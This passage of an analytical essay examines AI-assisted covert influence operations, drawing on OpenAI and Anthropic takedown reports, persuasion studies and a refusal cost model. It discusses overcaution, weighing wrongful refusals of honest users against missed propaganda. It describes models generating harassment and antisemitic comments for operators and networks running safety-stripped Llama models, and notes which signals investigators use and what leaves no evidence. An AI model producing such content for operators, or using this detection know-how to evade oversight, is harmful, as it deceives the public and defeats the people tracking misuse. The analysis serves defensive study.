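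Some writers reject the assumption that foreign influence needs a special justification. Outside the Beltway's *Foreign Interference in Elections* quotes the law professor Ilya Somin, who argues that efforts to influence other countries' elections are not all wrong, and that the wrong ones are usually wrong for other reasons. The blog's author thinks Somin goes too far. *Protecting Democracy by Commingling Polities*, largely a response to Ohlin, argues for accepting foreign influence and even interference. In *The Case for Foreign Electoral Subversion* (2018), the philosopher Cécile Fabre considers secret election interference as an option between war and doing nothing.

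These views deserve more weight than they usually get. An Iranian whose city American aircraft are bombing has more at stake in American politics than most Americans do, but has no vote. If war is sometimes justified to stop a government from committing atrocities, it is hard to see why secretly planting a cartoon could never be. But a foreigner's stake in a decision is mainly a reason to hear them out, and foreigners can often make their case openly. Deception may be justified when nothing else would prevent something terrible, as lying to a murderer is. The wrong of covert influence can therefore be outweighed, but not by the contractor's wish to hold back a rival's AI industry.

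The membership argument adds to the argument about hidden sources by explaining why it matters that the agent gave Dana Miller a home in Dayton, since a council gives extra weight to residents' views. But the wrong it identifies is falsely claiming to belong to the group that decides, and someone from Indiana who posed as a Dayton resident would do the same on a smaller scale.

International lawyers have not settled whether such operations are illegal. Völkerrechtsblog's *Foreign Election Interference* (2022) argues that foreign election interference violates self-determination, but Völkerrechtsblog's *Tackling Foreign Election Interference Through Self-Determination* (2023) finds little clarity about disinformation on social media. Tsagourias's *Electoral cyber interference, self-determination and the principle of non-intervention in cyberspace* (2019) treats control over choices as the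 baseline of intervention, and one cartoon about a mayor falls far short of that.

### What the TikTok ruling left open

The U.S. Supreme Court could have ruled on covert foreign manipulation in 2025 but did not. Congress had passed a law that would effectively ban TikTok unless its American operation was separated from Chinese control. The government gave two reasons for the law: China could collect data on 170 million American users, and it could secretly alter what they saw by controlling the algorithm that recommends videos. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the appeals court that heard the case first, found both reasons compelling.

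The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) upheld the law requiring TikTok to be sold or banned solely because of concerns about China's access to users' data. The justices concluded that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, so they did not decide whether the fear of manipulation could also justify it. They also stressed that their holding was narrow. The ruling therefore leaves open whether the government may restrict speech to stop covert foreign manipulation.

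Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was glad that the Court had not endorsed the manipulation rationale. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote, since editors of all kinds make choices they don't explain. This is a fair warning about algorithms, but it does little to defend Dana Miller, because an editor who quietly drops a story still publishes under the newspaper's name. In addition, the worry about TikTok was that someone might secretly rearrange real people's videos, whereas the agent invents the person.

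The ruling repeats in a footnote that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An agent who posts from abroad for a foreign ministry would probably have none either, but under *Lamont* the cartoon's American readers still have theirs.

### One office, thirty voices

The last argument concerns numbers:

1. People treat the number of independent voices behind a view as evidence, both about the view and about what their neighbours think.
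2. Thirty accounts that one office runs look like thirty independent voices.
3. It is wrong to mislead people deliberately about how widely others hold a view.

Mistaking one source for many can cause a large error. Suppose a reader thinks Dayton's electricity bills are as likely as not to have risen sharply, and multiplies the odds that they have by 1.2 for each household that complains. Thirty independent complaints would bring the odds to 1.2³⁰, or about 237 to 1. If one office wrote all thirty and would have written them whatever happened to the bills, the odds should still be even. Readers don't do this calculation, but they can make the same mistake.

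One objection is that exaggerating one's support is ordinary politics. Lobby groups give themselves grand names, and parties bus supporters to rallies. McIntyre acted independently, with a little help from her son and a friend, but she wrote some of her leaflets on behalf of "parents" and "tax payers". The first Ohio court to hear the case found that she had not misled the public.

Readers can allow for most of this exaggeration. They know that anyone can claim to speak for a group, and they treat a leaflet as a single source. They can't easily do the same with thirty fake profiles that have different names, faces and home towns, because each looks like a separate person. The difference is one of degree, and there is no obvious number of fake accounts at which exaggeration becomes fraud.

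A council member who wants to know whether residents are angry about a data centre needs to know how many of them are. Someone might also object that voters should think for themselves and ignore the crowd, which is good advice for deciding whether the data centre is worth having but doesn't help the council member.

This argument applies to a local developer with thirty fake supporters as much as to a foreign ministry. But it barely applies to Dana Miller if she is the agent's only account, because she adds just one false voice.

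### The cartoon and its use

The table applies the three arguments to the blindfold cartoon and some variations.

| Who posts it | False source? | Outsider posing as a member? | False numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign agent, as Dana Miller of Dayton | Yes | Yes | By one |
| Foreign agent, under the ministry's name | No | No | No |
| Real nurse, under her own name | No | No | No |
| Real nurse, under an obvious pen name | No | No | No |
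| Real nurse, as thirty invented neighbours | Yes | No | Yes |

The cartoon is the same in every row, so something else must change the answers. All three arguments are objections to how the cartoon is later posted (under a false identity, while pretending to belong to the community, or through a fake crowd), not to the drawing itself. A critic of the drawing would need a different reason, such as that the mayor had in fact read the contract, and that reason would apply equally to the nurse.

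Some requests are harder to separate from their use. "I'm a nurse in Dayton and my bill has doubled" is a lie if the agent posts it but may be true if the nurse does. Suppose someone asks for thirty invented residents, with jobs, children and grievances, to use as profiles for accounts that will comment on the data centre. Hardly anyone could use the profiles honestly in that way, so whoever writes them is making part of the deception.

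This affects what an assistant, or the company behind it, could be responsible for. McIntyre wrote her leaflets on a home computer and paid a professional printer to make more copies. Ohio's law applied to anyone who might "write, print, post, or distribute" unsigned campaign literature, so its wording covered the printer too.

Printers had faced this problem two centuries earlier. In 1787 an anonymous supporter of the proposed American constitution warned that agents of "foreign enemies" would fill the press with objections to it. Benjamin Russell, a Boston editor who supported the constitution, then refused to print its opponents' essays unless they left a name he could make public. Thomas recounts that Russell apparently backed down after widespread criticism. The rule applied only to the constitution's opponents, and it would have silenced honest critics who had reason to stay anonymous.

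A printer is responsible for libel he can read on the page and for knowingly helping a customer pass leaflets off as somebody else's. It would be unreasonable to blame him for every customer's secret plans. By the same reasoning, the company behind an assistant is responsible for the accuracy of the blindfold cartoon, as far as the assistant can check it, and for any fake residents the assistant knowingly supplies. Its share of the blame for Dana Miller's post depends on what it had reason to suspect from the request and what its staff could later see in the agent's account.

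## What a request reveals about its sender

How much reason a company had to suspect a sender depends on how much of the sender's activity it looked at. A single request for a cartoon shows almost nothing about the sender's intent. A whole conversation shows more, and an account's history more still. Investigators can often infer intent once they compare several accounts with what appears online. For example, the users described in OpenAI's June 2026 report on Chinese influence operations asked for ordinary-looking political cartoons, and OpenAI later worked out, at least roughly, who they were.

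### What ChatGPT drew and what it refused

OpenAI banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, both probably run from China. Users in one cluster, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", asked for comic strips about a power grid operator's capacity auction, based on an article from a regional newspaper that OpenAI describes as legitimate. They wanted the accompanying comments to attribute rising prices to data centres and AI, and to argue that ordinary households end up paying. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the material with links to real news stories.

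In the other cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", users asked for cartoons about American trade and technology policy. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reports that they wanted the pictures to show only President Trump, and not China or its leader, Xi Jinping. They also asked for short comments accusing the United States of seeking technological dominance and betraying its allies for profit. Most of the comments were in English, but some were in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan.

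ChatGPT produced cartoons for both clusters. The "Data Center Bandwagon" users also asked for public information about Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as "Teacher Li", and then for short insults to post at his team's X account. According to OpenAI, its models would not generate inflammatory or personal attacks on him. Refusing required no information about the sender, because the request itself was for abuse aimed at a named critic.

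The models did not always refuse. They gave "Tech and Tariffs" users comments that harassed Chinese dissidents and others that repeated slanders about Jewish money controlling public opinion. OpenAI describes these requests without printing them, so a reader can't tell whether the wording was milder or the models were inconsistent. The same users asked ChatGPT to design a system to monitor critics on social media. It gave them about 500 words on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it.

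### One prompt

Even the details of the "Data Center Bandwagon" request would fit the Ohio campaigner, who would probably also start from a local newspaper and would certainly want the strip to mention household bills.

The instruction about Trump and Xi looks more revealing because it is probably more common among people who write to please Beijing, but it is still thin evidence about any one sender. An American who dislikes tariffs has no obvious reason to mention Xi. However, a cartoon about a trade war with China may well include Xi even if the request doesn't mention him, so a cartoonist who wants to mock only Trump would say so.

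Some senders state their purpose openly. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and then became prime minister. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the plan involved fake social media accounts complaining about the cost of living, and emails to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to advise on it. Here too the user's employer was irrelevant, because the user had described the deception in the request.

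People can be surprisingly candid with a chatbot. OpenAI also mentions scam workers in Cambodia who asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Another user, probably in Russia, asked for an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize and said the aim was to antagonise Trump's team. That motive isn't incriminating in itself, since an honest columnist might share it.

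So the claim that intent is invisible holds for one kind of prompt, a request for lawful political content that gives no reason. Unfortunately, most satirists send this kind of prompt.

### A conversation

The sender's purpose becomes clearer as requests accumulate. "Tech and Tariffs" users often asked for a set number of comments at once, each within a short character limit and in a colloquial tone. The "Data Center Bandwagon" users wanted text in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. A single complaint in a nurse's voice could be for a short story or a training exercise, but it would be much harder to find an innocent explanation for forty complaints, each in a different voice, all about the same capacity auction and all short enough for X.

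Volume alone proves little, because the person who runs a charity's social media also orders posts in batches. Asking for arguments on both sides also proves little, because a teacher preparing a class debate would do the same. OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025) describes a network, again from China, that generated comments for and against tariffs and often produced material for opposing sides in the same session. But its users also did two things a teacher would have no reason to do. They asked when to post for the largest audience, and they made logos for fictitious people, mainly American veterans who criticised their government.

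Most of the evidence at this level comes from requests that each have an innocent explanation, but whose explanations don't fit together. Sometimes, though, they nearly do. OpenAI banned a small group of accounts whose users drafted emails inviting American state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations, and asked for help installing face-swapping software. It conceded that these requests sometimes resembled ordinary recruitment or software support. From the users' fake corporate identity and their interest in geopolitics, it inferred only "a possible intention for adversarial recruitment". OpenAI reached this cautious conclusion after reading everything the accounts had written, and a model answering the first email request would have had far less evidence.

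### An account's history

The most incriminating documents in these cases are office paperwork. About two weeks after ChatGPT refused to help with a plan against Takaichi, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user also had it edit other such reports, which described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than a hundred tactics for silencing critics of the Chinese Communist Party.

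The campaign went ahead without ChatGPT despite the refusal. OpenAI learned far more about the user from the editing requests ChatGPT accepted than from the planning request it refused.

The June cases look similar. "Data Center Bandwagon" users had ChatGPT write and edit reports on their work, and uploaded one that set out their objectives for influencing public opinion. OpenAI judged that they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial government clients. In "Tech and Tariffs", one user called its accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform, and told ChatGPT to write content that would benefit China. Other prompts used the vocabulary of China's public security system, for example in questions about how risky public opinion was becoming on protests, petitioners, traffic enforcement and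 crowds in Shanghai.

OpenAI hedges its conclusions to different degrees. It says the "Data Center Bandwagon" users were "likely" contractors, but does not say what evidence pointed to the company or to its clients. It claims less about "Tech and Tariffs", saying only that the accounts were probably supporting activities aligned with the Communist Party's interests, which is much weaker than saying they acted on the party's orders. OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

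Even good evidence about who the users were doesn't fully show what they were trying to do. OpenAI thinks the electricity comics were meant to test arguments against American AI infrastructure, and it may be right. But one of the uploaded reports described posts about current affairs as partly a way to establish an account, so a contractor who needed something to post might have picked electricity prices because they were in the news that week.

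Operators in other countries wrote similar paperwork. WGBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes an operation whose members used ChatGPT to write a performance review of how they had set it up and run it. Their social media accounts behaved much as the review described. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a Russian operation in Latin America whose operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors and less often to produce fake material, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators wanted to save effort, as most users do, "but in this case it helped get them caught", the researcher Darren Linvill told NPR.

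Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, adds that the Russian reports discussed wages, hiring and dismissals at a supposed Latin American think tank, the Social Research Center. These details persuaded OpenAI that the operators controlled the centre rather than just observing it. Reports to a boss are less reliable about results, and NPR noted that the same operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

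The tasks in an account's history can also reveal an operation, even if the user never admits to one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that sold political influence to clients in several countries. The service ran over a hundred accounts on X and Facebook, each with an invented personality and political leaning. Claude wrote their replies and decided whether each one should like, share, answer or ignore a given post by someone else. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts.

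The opinions this service promoted were mostly moderate, and nothing it posted went viral. A model that judged each reply by its content would have found little objectionable. Anthropic's investigators found the case using the company's classifiers and summaries of many conversations.

Anthropic could see that the operator was deceiving people, but not on whose behalf. It thought the clients' messages were consistent with state campaigns but said it had not confirmed this. Some covert campaigns have no apparent state behind them. In one that OpenAI dismantled, users in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere generated comments supporting an alleged Russian cult leader whom police had arrested in Argentina. The operators had written instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account. The evidence for coordination was about as good as in any state case.

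The published cases are a biased sample, because they come from operators whom a company caught, and many of those had pasted their own work reports into the product. An operator who only asks for cartoons leaves much less evidence, and nobody knows how many such operators there are.

### Accounts compared with public posts

When investigators find a model's text online, they learn how the sender used it. In a case linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, one prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. None of those accounts had a declared connection to Rybar, and it is hard to think of an honest reason for posting the tweets that way.

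Investigators can also use public posts to check what users say about themselves. One status report on the Takaichi campaign listed hashtags that its authors claimed to have launched. OpenAI found one of them, a rare phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont", on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, alongside memes that followed the plan's themes. Many of the accounts were created in late October, when the campaign was supposed to have started. ChatGPT does not appear to have made those memes, so a search of OpenAI's records would have missed them.

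"Tech and Tariffs" led to a wider network in the same way. Some of the X accounts that posted its material interacted with others that falsely claimed someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. Accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them without prompting from OpenAI. OpenAI concluded that they probably belonged to one operation. One account had also shared images of the Philippine president that appeared in an earlier Chinese campaign. OpenAI said this was not enough to establish a connection, which seems right, since anyone can repost an image.

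Other companies' records also help. Meta supplied the lead that started the "Uncle Spam" investigation. In an earlier case, described in OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), Meta confirmed that the Instagram account OpenAI had identified was connected to Iran.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT users in Russia who promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts with an address in Israel. Investigators checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One, on migration policy, carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. But a few real people in Israel also seem to have represented the institute at conferences and when submitting articles, and OpenAI said it could not determine how they were related to the operators in Russia.

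The staff of the Social Research Center did research in Latin America in good faith and apparently did not know that Russians were running the organisation, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. If one of them had asked an assistant to tidy up an interview summary, anything they said about the purpose of the work would have been sincere, but the summary would still have served a covert Russian operation. Even if the assistant had known exactly what the user believed and intended, that would not have revealed the operation.

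### The lowest rating

OpenAI rates influence operations from one to six on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, who now investigates such operations for OpenAI, designed the scale. He explains in *The Breakout Scale* that outsiders rarely know what an operation was trying to achieve, so the scale measures what they can observe: how far its material travelled between platforms and communities, and who picked it up.

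| Category | How far the material got | Operation that OpenAI placed there |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs" |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | "Uncle Spam" |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Promotion of the International Burke Institute |
| Four | Mainstream media repeated it | Iranian operators posing as seven journalists |
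| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people repeated it | The Russian operation behind the Social Research Center |
| Six | It led to a policy response or other concrete action, or called for violence | None of these |

"Tech and Tariffs" got the lowest rating because OpenAI saw its posts only on X, with no sign that they had spread further. Most of the posts got little or no visible engagement. OpenAI did not rate "Data Center Bandwagon" separately, but it also found no evidence that the operation had spread beyond its own accounts.

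The October 2026 operations had more success by using other people's credibility. The Iranians placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, though OpenAI could not say who had hired or directed them. The Russians claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. NPR reported that when the story reached Poland, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera.

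The scale measures spread, which is a poor guide to whether anybody changed their mind or to the quality of the writing. Of the six Rybar tweets that came from one prompt, the most successful got over 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

Ratings can also rest on bad evidence. OpenAI (2025) had put an operation called Stop News in Category Three largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Researchers, including the French government agency VIGINUM, later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* raises the more basic objection that some operations don't need a large audience. The influence-for-hire service that Anthropic found was trying to build long relationships with real users, so a scale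 based on breakouts would underrate it.

A low rating therefore suggests only that few people saw the June cartoons. It does not make the senders any more innocent, and it would not help a model decide whether to draw the next one.

### What outsiders can check

With patience, outsiders can verify that a hashtag exists or that an institute copied its articles, but they cannot verify that a particular ChatGPT account wrote a post, what else its user asked for, or where that user was. OpenAI publishes screenshots of public posts but mostly just describes the prompts and uploaded documents. For "Data Center Bandwagon", a reader can therefore check that accounts on X posted electricity comics, and perhaps that those accounts look fake, but has to trust OpenAI about the provincial government clients.

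Companies have a decent reason not to publish their evidence, since doing so would mean publishing what people typed in private. Even outsiders who work with a company may not see it. In an Anthropic research pilot unrelated to attribution, external researchers never had access to raw conversations.

OpenAI also has an interest in finding that foreigners are stirring up criticism of the AI industry. It depends on data centres, and "Tech and Tariffs" was connected to accounts that attacked the company by name. This interest is a reason to want someone else to examine the records, but it isn't evidence that the finding is false, and OpenAI did volunteer that the campaigns had failed.

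A denial from an accused organisation doesn't settle much, because an honest one would also protest. The International Burke Institute issued a heated statement disputing a Le Monde report on OpenAI's findings, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The statement named no author, though an honest organisation would presumably sign its name, and it did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner of the institute.

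### The exile who looks like an operator

Suppose a cartoonist called Wen moved from Chengdu to Toronto after the police questioned her about her drawings. She writes to ChatGPT in Chinese because she thinks in it, using the simplified characters of mainland China. She uses a VPN to hide her location because she worries about surveillance. She wants an English cartoon mocking Trump's tariffs, which have hurt her brother's furniture shop. She asks ChatGPT to leave Xi out because her parents are still in Chengdu.

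Her caution would be reasonable. The user behind the Takaichi plan described plain-clothes officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives. Her request also shares its language, connection and subject with the requests in "Tech and Tariffs", and leaves out the same thing.

| Signal | Why an operator would show it | Why Wen might show it | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
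| Prompts in Simplified Chinese | Works in China | First language | No |
| VPN | OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China | Fear of surveillance | No |
| English satire of Trump | The client wants it | Her own opinion | No |
| Trump but never Xi | The client's sensitivities | Her parents' safety | Hardly |
| "Water army", police vocabulary | Describes the user's own job | Describes the people who harass her | Only in context |
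| Batches of short comments | Accounts to fill | Captions to choose from | A little |
| Many invented Americans with the same complaint | A false crowd | Fiction, at a stretch | Usually |
| Progress reports on fake accounts | A superior wants them | A leaked document to translate | Usually |
| One batch of text on many supposedly unrelated accounts | The campaign itself | Others may have copied her | Yes, if the timing fits |

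The signals near the top of the table indicate that the sender probably comes from China and cares about politics, which is true of both operators and the people they try to silence. Combining the signals doesn't help much, because they tend to occur together in exiles as well. How much they should count also depends on how many honest Chinese speakers use ChatGPT for each operator who does.

The signals near the bottom describe conduct. With the police vocabulary, for instance, it matters whose activity the words describe. Wen might upload a leaked plan for a "water army" and ask what is in it, whereas the "Tech and Tariffs" user wanted comments for its own water army. A model or an investigator can often distinguish these requests, but a keyword filter can't.

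Wen's account of herself would carry less weight than she might hope, because anybody can type it. The "Data Center Bandwagon" users posed as Chinese immigrants living in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors, when they wrote to encourage a YouTuber to air criticism of America. Her story becomes more credible if it stays the same for months, since those users needed several biographies and she has only her own.

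Evidence from public posts can also mislead investigators. Five accounts that appeared to impersonate the dissident Hui Bo opened on the social network Bluesky on one day in December 2024. If fake accounts like these copied Wen's cartoons, a careless investigator might conclude that she ran them. The order of the posts would help to clear her, since the copies would appear after her originals.

The February report shows a more direct danger. The main user it covers described filing false complaints to get dissidents' social media accounts shut down, sometimes with AI-generated screenshots as evidence. The operators claimed to have filed thousands of reports against Hui's replies on X. OpenAI could not confirm this, but it found in November 2025 that X had restricted Hui's account.

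Neither that report nor the June one gives the number of honest users OpenAI investigated or banned by mistake, so nobody outside the company knows how often this happens to people like Wen. An operator who wanted her banned could report her to OpenAI as a Chinese propagandist and truthfully cite her language, VPN and Trump cartoons as evidence. Her full history would contain no invented Americans or progress reports, but that could protect her only if investigators read it before closing her account.

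## The costs of wrong refusals and missed propaganda

Closing Wen's account would be a false positive, because the company would be treating an honest user as malicious. Drawing the contractor's comic strip would be a false negative. Without better evidence about senders, a company can make fewer mistakes of one kind only by making more of the other, so it needs some idea of how bad each kind is.

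### What propaganda does to its readers

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI propaganda. It was run in December 2021 with GPT-3, which is primitive by current standards. The team took six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably run for Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two with the article's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate, and had it write three new versions.

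The 8,221 American participants first rated the main points of four articles they had not read. They then read articles on the other two topics and rated the main points of those. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Among people who had read nothing on the topic, 24.4 per cent agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version.

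A little human help closed the gap. When the researchers dropped two of the 18 AI articles because they missed the point, agreement reached 45.6 per cent. Better-written prompts brought it to 46.4 per cent. With those prompts and only the best of the three articles on each topic, it was 52.7 per cent, higher than for the human propaganda. But the researchers identified the best articles from the survey results, which an operator would not have before publishing, so the last figure is flattering. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the AI's effect as 21.2 points, which matches the result after dropping the two articles.)

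These effects are large partly because participants had agreed to read the articles, many of the claims were obscure, and the questions came straight afterwards. For a company deciding whether to refuse, comparing the AI's articles with the human ones is more useful, because an operator will usually publish something else if an assistant refuses. The effect of GPT-3's articles was between 3.9 points smaller and 5.3 points larger than that of the human ones.

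*Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a Russian influence operation that adopted AI halfway through. The operation ran DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023, the site mostly copied articles word for word from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. On 20 September, it began publishing stories rewritten by AI instead, many of them from Fox News. Some still contained the model's notes to its user, including one that described the article as "critical of the US position backing the war in Ukraine".

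The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, daily output was 2.4 times that of the busier part of the earlier period. The articles also covered a wider range of topics, with more about guns and crime even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel. They then showed 880 American adults articles about Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets raised agreement with the article's main point, with no statistically significant difference between them. Readers of both sets found the website equally credible.

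AI gave the operators more articles that worked about as well as the old ones, though Wack and colleagues could not rule out that something else at the site had changed at the same time. They also think the AI articles served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper so that it could plant fabricated stories. One of those stories, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users and some members of Congress.

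Newer experiments mostly test chatbots that argue with people, and the models have become very good at it, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports. But a comic strip can't answer a reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations about British politics with a 200-word message from the same model. The conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than the message with one model and 52 per cent more with another, which implies that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points on a hundred-point scale. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

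A seven-point shift in opinion may have little effect on what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found effects on behaviour, but they did not correlate with the effects on attitudes. A survey showing that a message changes opinions therefore can't establish that it would change a vote on a data centre.

### Whether satire persuades

None of those experiments used satire, which seems to be less persuasive than its reputation suggests. Burgers and Brugman (2022), in *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion*, combined 70 experiments with almost 23,000 participants and found only limited evidence that satirical news persuades people overall. People enjoyed it more than regular news but were also more likely to discount it as a joke. The persuasive effect was stronger when the satire targeted people or organisations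 rather than issues, so a cartoon of Trump would probably persuade more than a strip about electricity prices. The effect was also stronger on television than online or in print, which would not help either the cartoon or the strip.

In a later experiment, the apparent effect of satire depended on what it was compared with. Brugman, Burgers and Beukeboom (2025), in *More engagement equals more persuasion?*, adapted an article from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* about McDonald's advertising its healthier food. Some participants read the satire, others read a straight report on the same campaign, and a third group read about Adidas selling more sustainable clothing. In both the United States (679 people) and the Netherlands (675), the satire left readers more distrustful of McDonald's than the straight report did, but no more distrustful than the Adidas article did. A likely explanation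 is that the straight report improved readers' opinion of McDonald's and the satire did little to harm it.

Individuals may be easier to hurt with satire. Kellogg Insight's *Does Satire Soften the Blow of Criticism?* (2025) describes research by Hooria Jazaieri and Derek Rucker, who showed over 1,300 people videos that either parodied or directly criticised one of twenty famous men. Viewers found the two kinds equally critical but rated the parodied men's reputations lower. Because real videos differ in many ways besides humour, the researchers also wrote a satirical and a critical headline about the football manager José Mourinho. The satirical one again did more damage and, in a further study, made people rate him as less capable of thought and feeling.

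But an honest cartoonist's joke would do the same damage to Mourinho, without the false identity that a foreign contractor adds. Losing some dignity to a cartoon is an ordinary hazard of a politician's job, and it would be odd to count this as a harm only when a foreign contractor ordered the cartoon.

### Who sees it

OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that AI did not appear to have been decisive in drawing attention to the operations it had investigated. The popularity of the accounts that posted the material seemed to matter more. OpenAI's best evidence was the six Rybar tweets, which came from one prompt but had view counts that differed by a factor of more than 2,000. Popular accounts may have posted the better tweets, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

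*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same point more generally. Widely spread content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. If so, an operator with a mediocre cartoon and a popular account will usually do more harm than one with a brilliant cartoon and no followers. An assistant can affect the quality of the cartoon but not how many followers the operator has.

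Most operations reach few people. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, but none of the videos on its YouTube channel had more than four views when OpenAI checked. Its most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. According to the operators' report, social media companies removed almost 200 of their accounts within days. The Russian campaign for the International Burke Institute was much more elaborate, but OpenAI wrote that it also appears to have reached "relatively small audiences".

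### What the operator does next

A refusal prevents only the harm that the operator can't cause by other means. Before AI, operators could hire people. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) notes that Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people to influence American politics around the 2016 election. At its height the agency published almost 1,000 items a week, and its material reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. An AI assistant could easily produce more than the two or three items a week that each employee averaged, but the agency reached that audience without one.

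People are still useful to operators who have AI. Much of what the Social Research Center published in Latin America appears to have been original research by its unwitting local staff, according to Antoniuk. Operators often have money too. One of the Rybar proposals that OpenAI found had an annual budget of up to $600,000, which is enough to hire a cartoonist.

The other alternative is an open-weight model. DC Weekly had strong technical links to CopyCop, a larger Russian network, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. By 2025 the network had apparently stopped relying on Western AI services. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) identified two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with the safety training removed, that CopyCop was probably running on its own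 computers. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for them. The network set up more than 300 websites that year.

Operators may not need to remove the safety training. For *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. The open-weight models Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 4 passed on the claim in 66.5 and 78.3 per cent of their replies, respectively.

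These substitutes allow a very rough estimate of the share of harm that a refusal prevents. If harm were proportional to the number of articles, and DC Weekly could have found no other model, taking its AI away would have prevented at most 58 per cent of the harm (1 − 1/2.4). Both assumptions favour a high estimate. If the operator turns to human writers instead, and harm depends on how persuasive each article is, the most favourable result in Goldstein's experiment implies about 19 per cent, because the best AI articles raised agreement by 28.3 points and the human ones by 23. The ordinary AI articles were less persuasive than the human ones, which would put the share below zero.

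Refusing a propaganda request could also do more harm than good. An operator who gives up on ChatGPT after a refusal and installs Llama instead stops leaving evidence, such as the Takaichi status reports, where OpenAI's investigators can find it.

Refusals probably hinder small operators, such as a contractor with one client and no technical staff, more than large ones, but small operators also have the least reach.

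### When refusing is worth it

Honest users can go elsewhere too, but often with more difficulty. The Ohio campaigner has no staff cartoonist and may not know what an open-weight model is. If the campaigner gives up, the town also loses the strip. Boukes and Hameleers found in an experiment with 849 people that satirical corrections of false claims about crime rates worked as well as ordinary fact-checks, so a wrongly refused satirist may have been about to correct a lie. (The satire didn't reduce hostility between political camps, and increased it among people who already agreed.)

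A simple rule combines these considerations. Let p be the probability that the sender is working for a covert operation, given everything the company knows. Let H be the harm done if a covert operation uses the cartoon, r the fraction of that harm that a refusal would prevent, and C the harm done by refusing an honest user.

If the assistant draws the cartoon, the expected harm is pH. If it refuses, a covert operation still does the remaining (1 − r)H, and an honest user bears the cost C, so the expected cost is p(1 − r)H + (1 − p)C. Refusing is better when this is less than pH, which simplifies to:

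**p > C / (C + rH)**

Under this rule, if a correct refusal prevents ten times as much harm as a wrong one causes, the company can accept up to ten wrong refusals for each correct one.

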